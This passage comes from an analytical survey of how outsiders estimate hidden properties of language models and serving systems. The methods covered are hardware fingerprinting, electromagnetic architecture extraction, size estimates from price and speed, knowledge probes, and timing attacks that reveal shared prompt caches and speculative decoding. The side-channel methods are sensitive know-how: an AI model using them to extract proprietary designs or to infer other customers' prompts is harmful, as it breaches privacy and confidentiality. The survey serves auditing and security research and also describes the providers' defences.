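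Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these differences in the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens. When they could run their own copy of the model on the candidate machines, the classifier distinguished NVIDIA's A100 chip from its A6000 every time. A harder test combined three types of chip, two 16-bit number formats and three versions of the attention software. The classifier identified the right one of the 18 combinations in 83.9% of cases, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. All the mistakes involved one of the two number formats.

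The method did much worse when the researchers trained the classifier on some models and tested it on others, as they would have to do for an undisclosed model. They report accuracy up to three times that of guessing, but in these tests the classifier had to identify a model's number format, not the chip it ran on. For language models, accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, against 25% for guessing.

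The methods had other limits even with a known model. In tests on image classifiers, one method couldn't distinguish two similar NVIDIA chips, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. The batch size also had to match because it affects the rounding too, but customers of a shared service can't see it. The classifier for language models used the scores of up to 256 possible tokens at each step, but according to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now show only the score of the chosen token.

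Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, have since done this without using any scores. They look for questions on which a model is so evenly split that a rounding difference can change its answer. One such question is whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The same 7-billion-parameter model gave "yes" a probability of 38% on one setup with an A100, and 50% and 56% on two setups with H100s, so its answer depended partly on the system running it.

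Researchers tested three small models on 30 combinations of chip and software. With the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero, their classifier identified every component correctly from the text alone, and 113 prompts were enough. This result is less surprising because the classifier only had to match the answers to those it had already seen from the same 30 systems. With the temperature above zero, it identified the type of chip in 58 to 78% of cases, against 33% for guessing. When the temperature differed from the one used in training, accuracy fell to between 34 and 42%.

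Fingerprinting could help a customer who rents a known open-weight model and wants to check that it really runs on an H100. It doesn't help much with an undisclosed model, because the tester has to know the model and run it on every candidate system beforehand. Wimbauer and colleagues say that this is infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the same reason, fingerprinting can't supply the missing β for NightVision, which needs a known machine to estimate an unknown model. If a company discloses neither its model nor its hardware, the tester can't use either method.

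If the machine's operator cooperates, the verifier can choose both the program and the input, so there is no unknown model to allow for. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving the operator a set calculation and using rounding differences in the results to identify the type of chip.

### Measurements on the chip itself

Someone with physical access to a chip can learn far more. The chip's power draw and the electromagnetic field around it change as it works, and a probe can record the field many millions of times a second. Researchers first used such recordings to extract secret keys from smartcards. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) showed that the shapes in these recordings can also reveal a neural network's architecture.

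This works because different kinds of layer leave different patterns. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, convolution layers, which slide a small filter across an image, produce repeating peaks, while ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, produces sharp spikes. In a simple network, an observer can count the layers from the number of repetitions. Counting is harder on hardware that performs many operations at once, including the chips that run language models, because the signals from those operations overlap. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes recovering a complete network, including its parameters, but from software that performs operations one at a time.

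The most accurate result on a commercial AI chip comes from Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*. They tried to recover the type and settings of every layer of a model running on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running AI models on devices such as cameras. They compared each layer's electromagnetic trace with traces of possible layers run on the same device, and chose the best match.

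Across 18 image-processing models, the method was 99.91% accurate on average. In MobileNet V2, which has 308 settings, it made one mistake, giving a layer 963 nodes instead of 965. Recovering each layer took about three hours of computing, so a 75-layer model such as ResNet-50 would take more than nine days. The method doesn't recover the model's parameters, and it can't always identify which earlier layers feed into a later one. In their tests, the researchers assumed that an attacker would guess these connections correctly.

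The 99.91% is the share of settings recovered correctly, while NightVision's 53% is an average numerical error, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But both methods estimate depth. Kurian and colleagues report no case of misidentifying a whole layer, so they presumably got the depth right for all 18 models. NightVision's depth estimates were off by about half on average, even though its task was easier in one respect. The layers of a language model are nearly identical, so it only had to count them, whereas the layers of an image model can each have different settings.

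### Why a probe does better than a timer

Most of the gap comes from how much information each measurement contains. A layer on the Edge TPU typically lasted 5 to 8 microseconds, during which the equipment took 6,000 to 10,000 samples. The trace shows where each layer begins and ends, so the researchers could work on one layer at a time. A remote timer gives one number for the whole request, including time spent in the queue and on the network.

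Timing reveals less than a trace, even when the researcher knows the processor. In a 2018 experiment listed by Kurian and colleagues, Duddu and colleagues timed networks on an Intel server processor. They recovered depth but no other design settings, and only for known models.

Calibration explains more of the difference. Kurian and colleagues ran their comparison layers on the same board as the unknown model, which avoided the kind of error that a wrong β introduces. They also knew the software, so they could pick each layer's configuration from a list of 5,530 possibilities. NightVision has to apply a β from known models to an unknown one, and there is no list of everything a provider might have built or changed.

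The Edge TPU also doesn't support batches of more than one, so each trace belonged to a single request. As one defence, Kurian and colleagues suggest running unrelated operations on the chip at the same time, which would blur the patterns. A busy data-centre server does something similar in normal use, because it serves other customers at the same time.

Results on more powerful chips are weaker. According to Kurian and colleagues, earlier electromagnetic work on GPUs recovered the general layout of a network or the settings of its convolution layers, but not a complete design. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined electromagnetic and timing signals to tell image models apart on a small GPU. None of these experiments recovered the design of a large language model running on data-centre chips, so the 99.91% figure is weak evidence of what a probe could learn there.

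An ordinary customer couldn't get a probe near such a chip, and anyone who could hold one against it would already know where the chip was. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who also studied the Edge TPU's electromagnetic signals, point out that physical access to small devices allows attacks that aren't feasible in a data centre.

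## Estimating the size of commercial models from speed and price

OpenAI and Anthropic publish per-token prices for GPT and Claude, and anyone can time the models' answers. Customers can't physically measure the chips that run these models, so analysts have combined speed and price to estimate how many parameters the models have.

### What the price adds

Speed alone is a poor guide to size because a provider can slow down any model by putting more users on each machine. The price limits how few users the provider can afford to serve at once. To avoid a loss, the provider has to earn back each chip's rental cost from the tokens the chip produces:

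users per chip = (rental cost per hour × markup) ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per user × price per token)

The markup is the price divided by the cost. Suppose an H200, a version of the H100 with larger and faster memory, costs $3 an hour, and a service sells output at $10 per million tokens and delivers 100 tokens a second to each user. Eight chips must then serve about seven users at a time to break even, or 27 at a markup of 4. This ignores what customers pay for their prompts. The analyst can then use a cost model like Erdil's to estimate how large a model eight chips could run for that many users at that speed.

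*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) applied this kind of reasoning to the leading models of the time. The last column of the table below comes from the formula above, using Erdil's rental cost of $3 an hour.

| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Users on eight H200s at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to about 55 | $30 | 4 |
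| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100–150 | $10 | 4–7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | 7 |

GPT-4o was two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo at a third of the price. A smaller model would explain the difference in speed. Smaller batches would not, unless OpenAI had also cut its markup, because each chip would have to serve roughly the same number of users to break even on either model.

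To estimate how much smaller GPT-4o is, Erdil started with the original GPT-4, assuming it had 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI had not published. Erdil then used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate how fast and how cheaply H200s could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. To comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second at its price, GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 225 billion parameters. Erdil rounded this to 200 billion and said it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of about 100 to 400 billion.

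Such a small size was believable because the open-weight models Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, already scored better than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

The square-root rule from Erdil's later work, in which time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count, allows a rough check using speed alone. GPT-4o is 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, so by this rule it would be 3.3 to 7.4 times smaller. If Turbo was as large as GPT-4, GPT-4o would have 240 to 540 billion parameters. But the rule is for services that use whatever number of chips gives the highest speed. If OpenAI ran both models on the same number of chips, and reading memory took nearly all the time, speed would be inversely proportional to size, and the same measurements would give 660 to 990 billion parameters.

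### What the estimate assumes

OpenAI may not have used H200s, or may have paid more or less than $3 an hour for them. With faster or cheaper chips, or with speculative decoding, a larger model could have reached the same speed at the same price. The cost model also assumes the most efficient batch size, which a real provider might not use.

If OpenAI charged several times its costs, each token was cheap to produce, which suggests a smaller model. Outsiders rarely know the markup. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70% in April 2026, and its margin on sales to developers at over 85% in July. Those margins imply prices at least 3.3 and 6.7 times the cost, so even well-informed estimates leave a wide range.

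Erdil also treated GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, presumably with the same proportion of parameters active for each token. If OpenAI had lowered that proportion, GPT-4o could have been faster and cheaper than GPT-4 with just as many total parameters.

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is looser. Erdil thought a very well optimised setup might run the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. Anthropic probably charged a substantial markup, so Sonnet was probably well below 1.8 trillion parameters. Sonnet also slowed down little with 100,000 tokens of text. Erdil doesn't explain how this affects the estimate, but a service already close to its hardware's limits should slow down as the KV cache grows, so the steady speed suggests some spare capacity. Erdil settled on about 400 billion parameters and called it a guess.

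The guess that Sonnet had 400 billion parameters depends heavily on the assumed markup. In Erdil's 2025 cost model, a Sonnet of that size would have cost at most about as much to run as Llama 3.1 405B at the same speed, or $1.31 per million tokens. Anthropic would then have been charging more than eleven times its cost. That is possible, but Anthropic could also have made money on a much larger Sonnet.

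The claim that leading models had shrunk since GPT-4 is more reliable than either estimate, because some errors cancel when an analyst compares two models from the same company. Erdil estimated that they had shrunk by close to a factor of ten, and expected the next generation to be as large as GPT-4 or slightly larger.

### One model at several speeds and prices

Even a comparison within one company can go wrong, because companies now sell the same model at several speeds. GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14 times as fast on Cerebras chips as in OpenAI's standard service. An analyst who mistook the faster service for a separate model and applied the square-root rule would conclude it was nearly 200 times smaller than the standard one.

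In this case, a careful analyst would see a warning sign in the price. Extra speed for the same model usually costs more, as it does with GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-4o was both faster and cheaper than its predecessor, whereas a paid fast mode would be faster but more expensive. That combination of higher speed and lower price is the best part of Erdil's argument, although better hardware or software can also make a model faster and cheaper.

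When a new model is faster and cheaper than its predecessor, it may be smaller or it may run on more efficient hardware, and speed and price alone don't show which. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens, while its successor, Opus 4.5, cost $25 and was faster. Some observers concluded that Anthropic had made the model much smaller. Others pointed out that Amazon was installing large groups of its new Trainium 2 chips in 2025, and that a big model runs much more efficiently on these than on the older machines.

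Comparing providers doesn't remove the problem. Li, He and colleagues found that providers of the same open-weight model tend to charge similar prices but run it at very different speeds. A formula that uses both price and speed would therefore give different sizes for one model, depending on which provider the analyst chose. Specialised chips can widen the gap further. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, yet on Cerebras hardware it runs at least six times as fast as GPT-4o did in 2024.

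### Claude Opus on Amazon's cloud

Comparing a closed model with an open-weight model on the same cloud platform can reduce these differences. The hope is that the chips, software and company's commercial choices are the same for both, so only the model differs.

Figures from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers and publishes their speeds, allow this comparison for Claude Opus 4.5. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, produced 57.37 tokens a second with Opus and 1,748 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The OpenAI model uses 5.1 billion active parameters at about 4 bits each, so it reads 2.55 gigabytes per token. The calculation has two steps:

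1,748 tokens per second × 2.55 GB per token ≈ 4,457 GB per second

4,457 GB per second ÷ 57.37 tokens per second ≈ 78 GB per token

If Anthropic stores each parameter of Opus 4.5 in 8 bits, the model has about 78 billion active parameters. If it uses 4 bits, the model has about 155 billion. The total depends on what proportion is active. GLM-5, a large Chinese open-weight model, has 40 billion active parameters out of 744 billion. With the same proportion and 8-bit parameters, Opus 4.5 would have about 1.5 trillion parameters in total.

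A comparison with larger models gives a similar answer. Amazon and Google reportedly both serve Opus at about half the speed of the big Chinese open-weight models. If those models have around 40 billion active parameters, Opus has around 80 billion. The larger models are a better basis for comparison than gpt-oss-120b, because fixed delays make up a larger share of a very small model's running time. Both comparisons assume that the cloud company runs the two models the same way.

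There is good reason to doubt that Bedrock runs the two models on the same hardware and software. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), most of the hardware used to train and run Opus 4.5 is Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. That describes Anthropic's infrastructure as a whole, not Bedrock in particular, but Amazon also rents out NVIDIA chips, so it could easily run the two models on different hardware. Even on identical chips, Anthropic's model might use different software for scheduling requests, reusing caches and drafting tokens.

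The first step of the calculation gives a rate of 4,457 gigabytes a second, which is a third more than one H100 can read. Amazon must therefore be using several chips, a faster chip, speculative decoding or some combination of these for gpt-oss-120b. The second step is valid only if Opus gets the same speedup from Amazon's setup. A model about thirty times as large would normally run on more chips, which would make 78 gigabytes an underestimate.

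Opus could be far larger and still run at the same speed. Amazon links 64 Trainium 2 chips into a system with 6 terabytes of memory. Each chip can read 2.9 terabytes a second, so together they could read 3 terabytes about 62 times a second. At one byte per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model would fit in half the memory. It could in theory reach 57 tokens a second even if every pass had to read all of its experts. Real systems lose time to communication and imperfect use of bandwidth, but speculative decoding could make up for that. Such a model could have several hundred billion active parameters.

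The price doesn't rule out this larger model either. Suppose each Trainium 2 chip costs $1.25 an hour, close to outside estimates. At $25 per million output tokens and 57 tokens a second per user, the 64 chips would break even with about 15 simultaneous users. With 77 users, Anthropic would be charging five times its cost, in line with SemiAnalysis's margin figures, and a smaller Opus would be more profitable still.

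Some analysts use more kinds of evidence. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) bases its estimate for Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's prices, the sizes and prices of comparable mixture-of-experts models, the supply of TPUs for training and serving, and the number of users. Supply and demand could help narrow down the batch size, but outsiders have to estimate most of these quantities too.

### Counting facts instead of seconds

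In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, published Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a test meant to estimate a model's size without relying on its serving stack. The estimate is based on how many obscure facts the model can recall. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it can give the year a minor museum opened only if that year is stored in its parameters. The number of facts a model can store should grow with its parameter count, whatever chips it runs on.

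The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Six reference models, from half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier holds questions that all six got wrong. In the original scoring, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal nothing and a wrong answer minus one. Li tested 89 open-weight models with known sizes and fitted a line:

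score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%. Solving for the parameter count gives 10^((0.719 − 0.132) ÷ 0.147) billion, or about 9.8 trillion. Li used unrounded figures and reported 9.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

The logarithm makes the result sensitive to small errors. An error of one percentage point changes the estimate by 17%, and an error of four and a half points doubles it. The largest model used to fit the line had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 also assumes that the line holds up to six times that size.

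Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems. According to the original paper, a model's score in a tier could go below zero, but the code replaced negative scores with zero. Small models guess wrongly more often, so this raised their scores the most and flattened the fitted line, so that a high score corresponded to a much larger model. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers shared a name.

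Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC take this drop as evidence that the method depends too much on arbitrary choices, and they don't offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

In a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC, Bojie Li largely agreed and listed results for different penalties for wrong answers and different sets of models. GPT-5.5's estimated size ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li also said that an AI agent had helped to produce the whole paper in about four days, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li has since revised the paper to drop the penalty and report ranges instead of single numbers.

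A better fit to the open models doesn't show which scoring is right. Li chose the original settings because they fitted those models best. Sturb and LawrenceC found that a smaller penalty fitted them slightly better, but gave sizes for the closed models that seemed much too low.

The basic idea proved more reliable than the numerical estimates. In open-weight models released between 2023 and April 2026, newer models of a given size recalled no more of these facts than older ones, a finding that held in every check Sturb and LawrenceC made. Scores on reasoning tests rose sharply over the same period, so they would be a much worse guide to size.

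### Why speed and recall can disagree

In a mixture-of-experts model, speed mostly reflects the number of active parameters. The number of facts the model can recall should reflect its total parameters, because facts can be stored in any of the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use.

Bojie Li's data fit this explanation. In the original analysis of 37 mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and active parameter count for 51%. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the difference is partly an artefact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so the active count varies little. When Li predicted each model's size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

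Speed doesn't cleanly separate active from total parameters either, because a busy server reads nearly all the experts in every pass. A timing estimate for such a service could fall anywhere between the two counts.

The two methods give different estimates for GPT-4o, though neither measurement need be wrong. Li's original analysis gives it 720 billion parameters, with an interval of 241 billion to 2.1 trillion, while Erdil's range is 100 to 400 billion. The ranges overlap, but the comparison with GPT-4 is harder to reconcile. If GPT-4o had an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, Li's line predicts that it would score about 13 points lower than GPT-4, but it scored 55.3% and GPT-4 scored 54.8%.

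One explanation is that OpenAI kept the total number of parameters roughly the same but used fewer of them for each token, so GPT-4o would know as much as GPT-4 and run faster. Erdil would then have been right that OpenAI had made the model much cheaper to run, but wrong about its total size. Differences in training are another possible explanation. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as an update to the later stages of Opus 4's training, so the two should be the same size, yet Li's original estimates were 1.4 trillion parameters for Opus 4 and 3.2 trillion for Opus 4.1. That difference corresponds to about five points, which is too small to explain the missing 13 but large enough to make the comparison unreliable.

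Li's original estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 trillion parameters, and the corrected estimate is 1.4 trillion. The corrected estimate is close to the 1.5 trillion estimated for Opus 4.5 from Bedrock's speeds and GLM-5's proportions. But the corrected interval runs from 245 billion to 8 trillion, so almost any plausible size would have fallen within it.

### Scoring the estimates

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of the models that Erdil estimated, so nobody can check those estimates yet. Knowledge probes are easier to check because many developers publish their models' sizes. The table gives total parameters in billions. Both sets of estimates come from Sturb and LawrenceC.

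| Model | Size given by developer | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | about 500 | 542 | 768 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |

All six corrected estimates are within a factor of 1.7 of the stated size, and five are within 1.6. The original estimate for Kimi K2.5 was three times too high, partly because Kimi was one of the reference models that defined the tiers. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3 without changing its size, so the gap between the estimates for those two models comes from something other than the number of parameters.

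Most of these results make the method look more accurate than it is, because the open-weight models in the table were also used to fit the line. Grok 4.20, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the only one that was not. According to gentic.news' *Grok 4.20 Emerges as Practical AI Contender* (2026), Musk told the blogger Brian Wang that a test version had about 500 billion parameters. Li's original estimate was 8% higher than that figure, and the corrected estimate was 54% higher.

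The Grok result is still weak support. A blog published Musk's figure two months before Li's paper, so the estimate wasn't a blind prediction. It also depends heavily on whether Grok reasons before answering. With reasoning switched off, Li's original estimate falls to 110 billion parameters and the corrected one to about 200 billion, both less than half of Musk's figure.

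## What changes in response time reveal about a running service

If a tester sends one service requests that differ only in their prompts and compares the response times, many of the unknowns that make a model's size hard to estimate, such as the chips and the batch size, cancel out. The comparison can't give a parameter count, but it can show how the service handles prompts and sometimes how the model is built.

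### What cancels in a comparison

The time to first token (TTFT) for a prompt of x tokens is roughly:

T(x) = a + h × W(x)

Here a is the sum of the fixed delays, W(x) is the work of processing the prompt, and h is the time the service needs per unit of work.

Suppose prompts of 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 tokens take 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Subtracting each time from the next removes any fixed delay and shows that the first extra 200,000 tokens add 2 seconds and the next 200,000 add 3. Dividing 3 by 2 removes the effect of hardware speed, because on chips half as fast the two steps would take 4 and 6 seconds and the ratio would still be 1.5. The tester can therefore tell that the work grows faster than the prompt's length without knowing anything about the chips. NightVision, the method of Ellis and colleagues, does need a value for the hardware's speed.

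The cancellation works only if a and h stay the same from one request to the next. On a busy service they change all the time, so testers have to hold them steady or average out the changes.

### How the wait grows with the prompt

OpenAI doubles its price for input tokens when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. In 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the two companies' response times differ in a similar way by measuring the time to first token (TTFT) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. It switched off the models' reasoning and used prompts of 50,000 to 850,000 tokens for the GPT models and 50,000 to 900,000 tokens for the Claude models.

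Every prompt began with the same 2,050 or so tokens, which the provider cached. The rest was a 16-digit number that changed each time, then a long passage from Project Gutenberg's books, then an instruction to reply "OK". The changing number stopped the service from reusing its cache for anything after it.

In early tests without caching, Claude's response times varied widely even among prompts of the same length. With the shared opening, the median deviation for Sonnet 5 at 250,000 tokens fell from 0.35 to 0.11 seconds. Epoch AI suspects that the opening led the provider to send all the requests to the same data centre or machine, but couldn't confirm this. The researchers sent the requests one at a time, in blocks that contained every length once in random order, so that a busy period would slow short and long prompts alike.

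Epoch AI then fitted a curve for each model:

TTFT = α + βx + γx²

The time is in seconds and x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. β represents work that grows in proportion to the prompt length, and γ represents work that grows with its square, as full attention does.

| Model | Requests | β | γ | 95% range for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
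| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

On both GPT models, response time climbs more steeply as prompts get longer. On Terra, 10,000 more tokens add 0.07 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds to a prompt of a million, which is slightly longer than any tested. On Sonnet 5 they add 0.13 seconds at either length. A single measurement could have missed this difference, because by the fitted curves a prompt of 850,000 tokens takes a little over 11 seconds on both Terra and Sonnet 5. A prompt half as long takes 4.5 seconds on Terra and 6 on Sonnet 5.

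A few very slow requests could bend a curve by chance. Queues can only lengthen a wait, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with two methods that treat part of the variation as added delay. The GPT curves bent about as much as before, and Sonnet 5's stayed nearly straight.

The evidence on Opus 5 is much weaker. The best estimate of γ for Opus 5 is small, but the range includes Terra's 8.0, so the two could have the same curvature. Epoch AI describes the Opus data as consistent with a straight line, and in an appendix as inconclusive, which seems fairer.

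Epoch AI attributes this to full attention playing a much smaller part in the Claude models. Open-weight models limit full attention in several ways. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use it in only one layer out of four. Others use sparse attention, which makes fewer comparisons but can still reach the whole text, or a sliding window, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens. The timings don't show which of these Anthropic uses, if any. A provider could also straighten the curve without changing the model, by assigning more chips to longer prompts.

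The GPT models probably don't use full attention throughout either. In Terra's fit, the quadratic term overtakes the linear one at 5.5 ÷ 8.0, or about 0.69 million tokens. Attention starts to dominate at about 16,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, by Ellis and colleagues' rule of thumb. A larger model would reach that point later, but forty times later is hard to explain by size alone. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use sliding-window attention, so Terra may too. Part of the gap could also come from other delays that grow in proportion to the prompt's length, such as the time to upload it.

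Epoch AI later compared two successive OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer model was slower at 50,000 tokens (2.3 seconds against 1.3) but faster at 850,000 (15.1 seconds against 17.4), and its γ was 59% lower. β, calculated from these figures, rose from about 9.6 to 11.7. Faster chips alone would have lowered both coefficients, so OpenAI probably changed the model's attention or the software that computes it. The estimates have no error ranges, so the rise in β may not be real, but the drop in γ is large.

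### Finding a cache by repeating prompts

A tester can also keep the length fixed and change only whether the service has seen the prompt before. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to look for caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024.

Their prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters, so nobody else was likely to have sent one with the same opening. To time a cache miss, they sent a new prompt once. To attempt a hit in the first round of tests, they sent a prompt 25 times, then sent it again and timed that response. They limited each answer to one token, so the total response time was the time to first token. They collected 250 measurements of each kind in random order.

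If a service has no cache, repeated and new prompts should have similar response times. Gu and colleagues checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of each set that finishes within a given time and finds the time where the repeated prompts' share exceeds the new prompts' share by the most. If 60% of the repeated prompts but only 5% of the new ones finish within 50 milliseconds, the gap at that time is 55 percentage points. The test then gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the biggest one found if there were no cache. They reported a cache only when this probability was below one in 100 million, and they used an even stricter limit when they ran several tests on one service.

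They found caches at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of these, a prompt from one customer could speed up a matching prompt from an unrelated one. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini shared their caches only within a customer's organisation, as Anthropic and OpenAI had documented, which is good evidence that the method works. The tests were also cheap, costing at most $8.44 each for the chat models.

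However, the audit could miss a cache. DeepSeek tells customers how many tokens came from its cache, so the researchers knew their repeated prompts had hit it, but they found no difference in response times. The other eight providers with negative results may have had caches too.

The number of repetitions also mattered. For text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of numbers for search, one or five earlier requests gave no clear result, while 25 gave a probability of about 3 in a trillion. Gu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI sent requests at random to several servers with separate caches, so after only a few repetitions a new request rarely reached a server that had cached the prompt. In one run of 25 identical prompts, six answers took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the other 19 took 76 to 280. The first fast answer was the tenth. All six fast answers also contained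 slightly different numbers from most of the slow ones, perhaps because the cache stored its contents at lower precision.

The audit's one finding about architecture also came from this model. Most language models that write text are "decoder-only", meaning each token draws only on earlier ones, so the stored results for the opening of a prompt remain valid if the ending changes. In an encoder, the other common design for embedding models, every token draws on the whole text, so a new ending changes the results for the opening too and the server can't reuse them.

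Gu and colleagues sent text-embedding-3-small prompts that were identical for the first 95% and then differed, and it answered some of them faster. Its output changed with the ending, so it wasn't returning a stored answer. If the model is a transformer, the family that includes nearly all current language models, it must be decoder-only, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. This conclusion doesn't require an estimate of the chip's speed, because an encoder couldn't reuse its work on the shared opening on any hardware. But it doesn't reveal the model's size. When the researchers tested Llama models of different sizes on one provider, they found no clear link between size and how easily they could detect the cache.

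### When predictable text comes faster

After the first token, the speed of an answer can depend on how predictable its text is. In speculative decoding, the draft model guesses predictable text correctly more often, so the main model accepts more tokens per pass. By the formula from Epoch AI's earlier work on inference costs, a five-token draft yields about 4.5 tokens per pass if each token has a 95% chance of acceptance, and 1.9 if the chance is 50%. The same model on the same chips would then produce the predictable text more than twice as fast.

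Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that some of OpenAI's models at the time answered easy requests faster than harder ones. They timed the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. The preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the full release in April 2024 was twice as fast.

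The timing shows that OpenAI had started using some method whose speed depends on the text. Speculative decoding is the best-known candidate, but Carlini and Nasr list several others, including models that skip layers for easy tokens. They don't claim to know which one OpenAI used.

The effect also complicates estimates of a model's size. Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by the April 2024 model's speed would have made the model seem half as large when it was counting as when it was writing code. Comparisons of two services should therefore use the same requests, preferably of several kinds. *Speedbumps* (2026) describes a way to construct prompts that make speculative decoding less efficient.

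### What providers have changed

Someone who shares a cache with other users or monitors their encrypted traffic can also learn something about their conversations from these timing differences. Providers have made several changes to prevent this.

After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI stopped the sharing that Gu and colleagues had found in text-embedding-3-small. It now documents its caching in detail and reports how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, so customers no longer need a timing test to detect caching. It also lets developers keep separate caches for different users of an app.

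Other changes disguise the streamed text. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure now add a random amount of filler to each piece of an answer, and Mistral does something similar. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for programmers, lists the filler as on by default, though customers can switch it off. The filler hides the length of each token from an eavesdropper but doesn't delay the token, so it should hardly affect the response times that customers measure.

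### What can still mislead a tester

Two requests can go to different machines, so the prompt may not be the only thing that changes between them. OpenAI keeps each cached text on individual machines and chooses a machine partly by how busy it is. Above 15 requests a minute, traffic may overflow to machines that don't hold the text. Epoch AI's requests to Terra, about four seconds apart, came to almost exactly 15 a minute. A tester who sends requests faster to finish before conditions change may therefore spread them over more machines. The machines may also have different hardware. Some of the slowest answers from text-embedding-3-small contained numbers that matched neither the usual answers nor the fast ones, and Gu and colleagues suggest that these answers came from a different type of chip.

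Load on the service is another problem. Sending long and short prompts in random order protects against a gradual slowdown, but not against a scheduler that makes long prompts wait longer in the queue. That extra wait would rise with prompt length in every block, and the tester could mistake it for a property of the model. Results also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr recorded timing patterns for several models and checked them over a month. The patterns for two Claude models held throughout, those for GPT-4 Turbo gradually became less useful, and the one for GPT-3.5 suddenly stopped working, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Gu and colleagues couldn't detect DeepSeek's cache by timing in 2024, but it may have become detectable since. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered a repeated question noticeably faster the second time.

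Buffering affects the gaps between tokens. A server may collect several tokens and send them together, so a long pause followed by a burst may not reflect how the model produced them. This happened occasionally with Claude 3 Opus, and Carlini and Nasr could line up two runs of the same prompt only after estimating how many tokens each packet held. *NetEcho* found similar clumps in text from DeepSeek and GPT models. Customers can count the tokens in each piece of their own answers, but they can't recover when the model generated each one. Buffering matters less for Epoch AI's study, which asked for a one-word answer and timed only its first piece.

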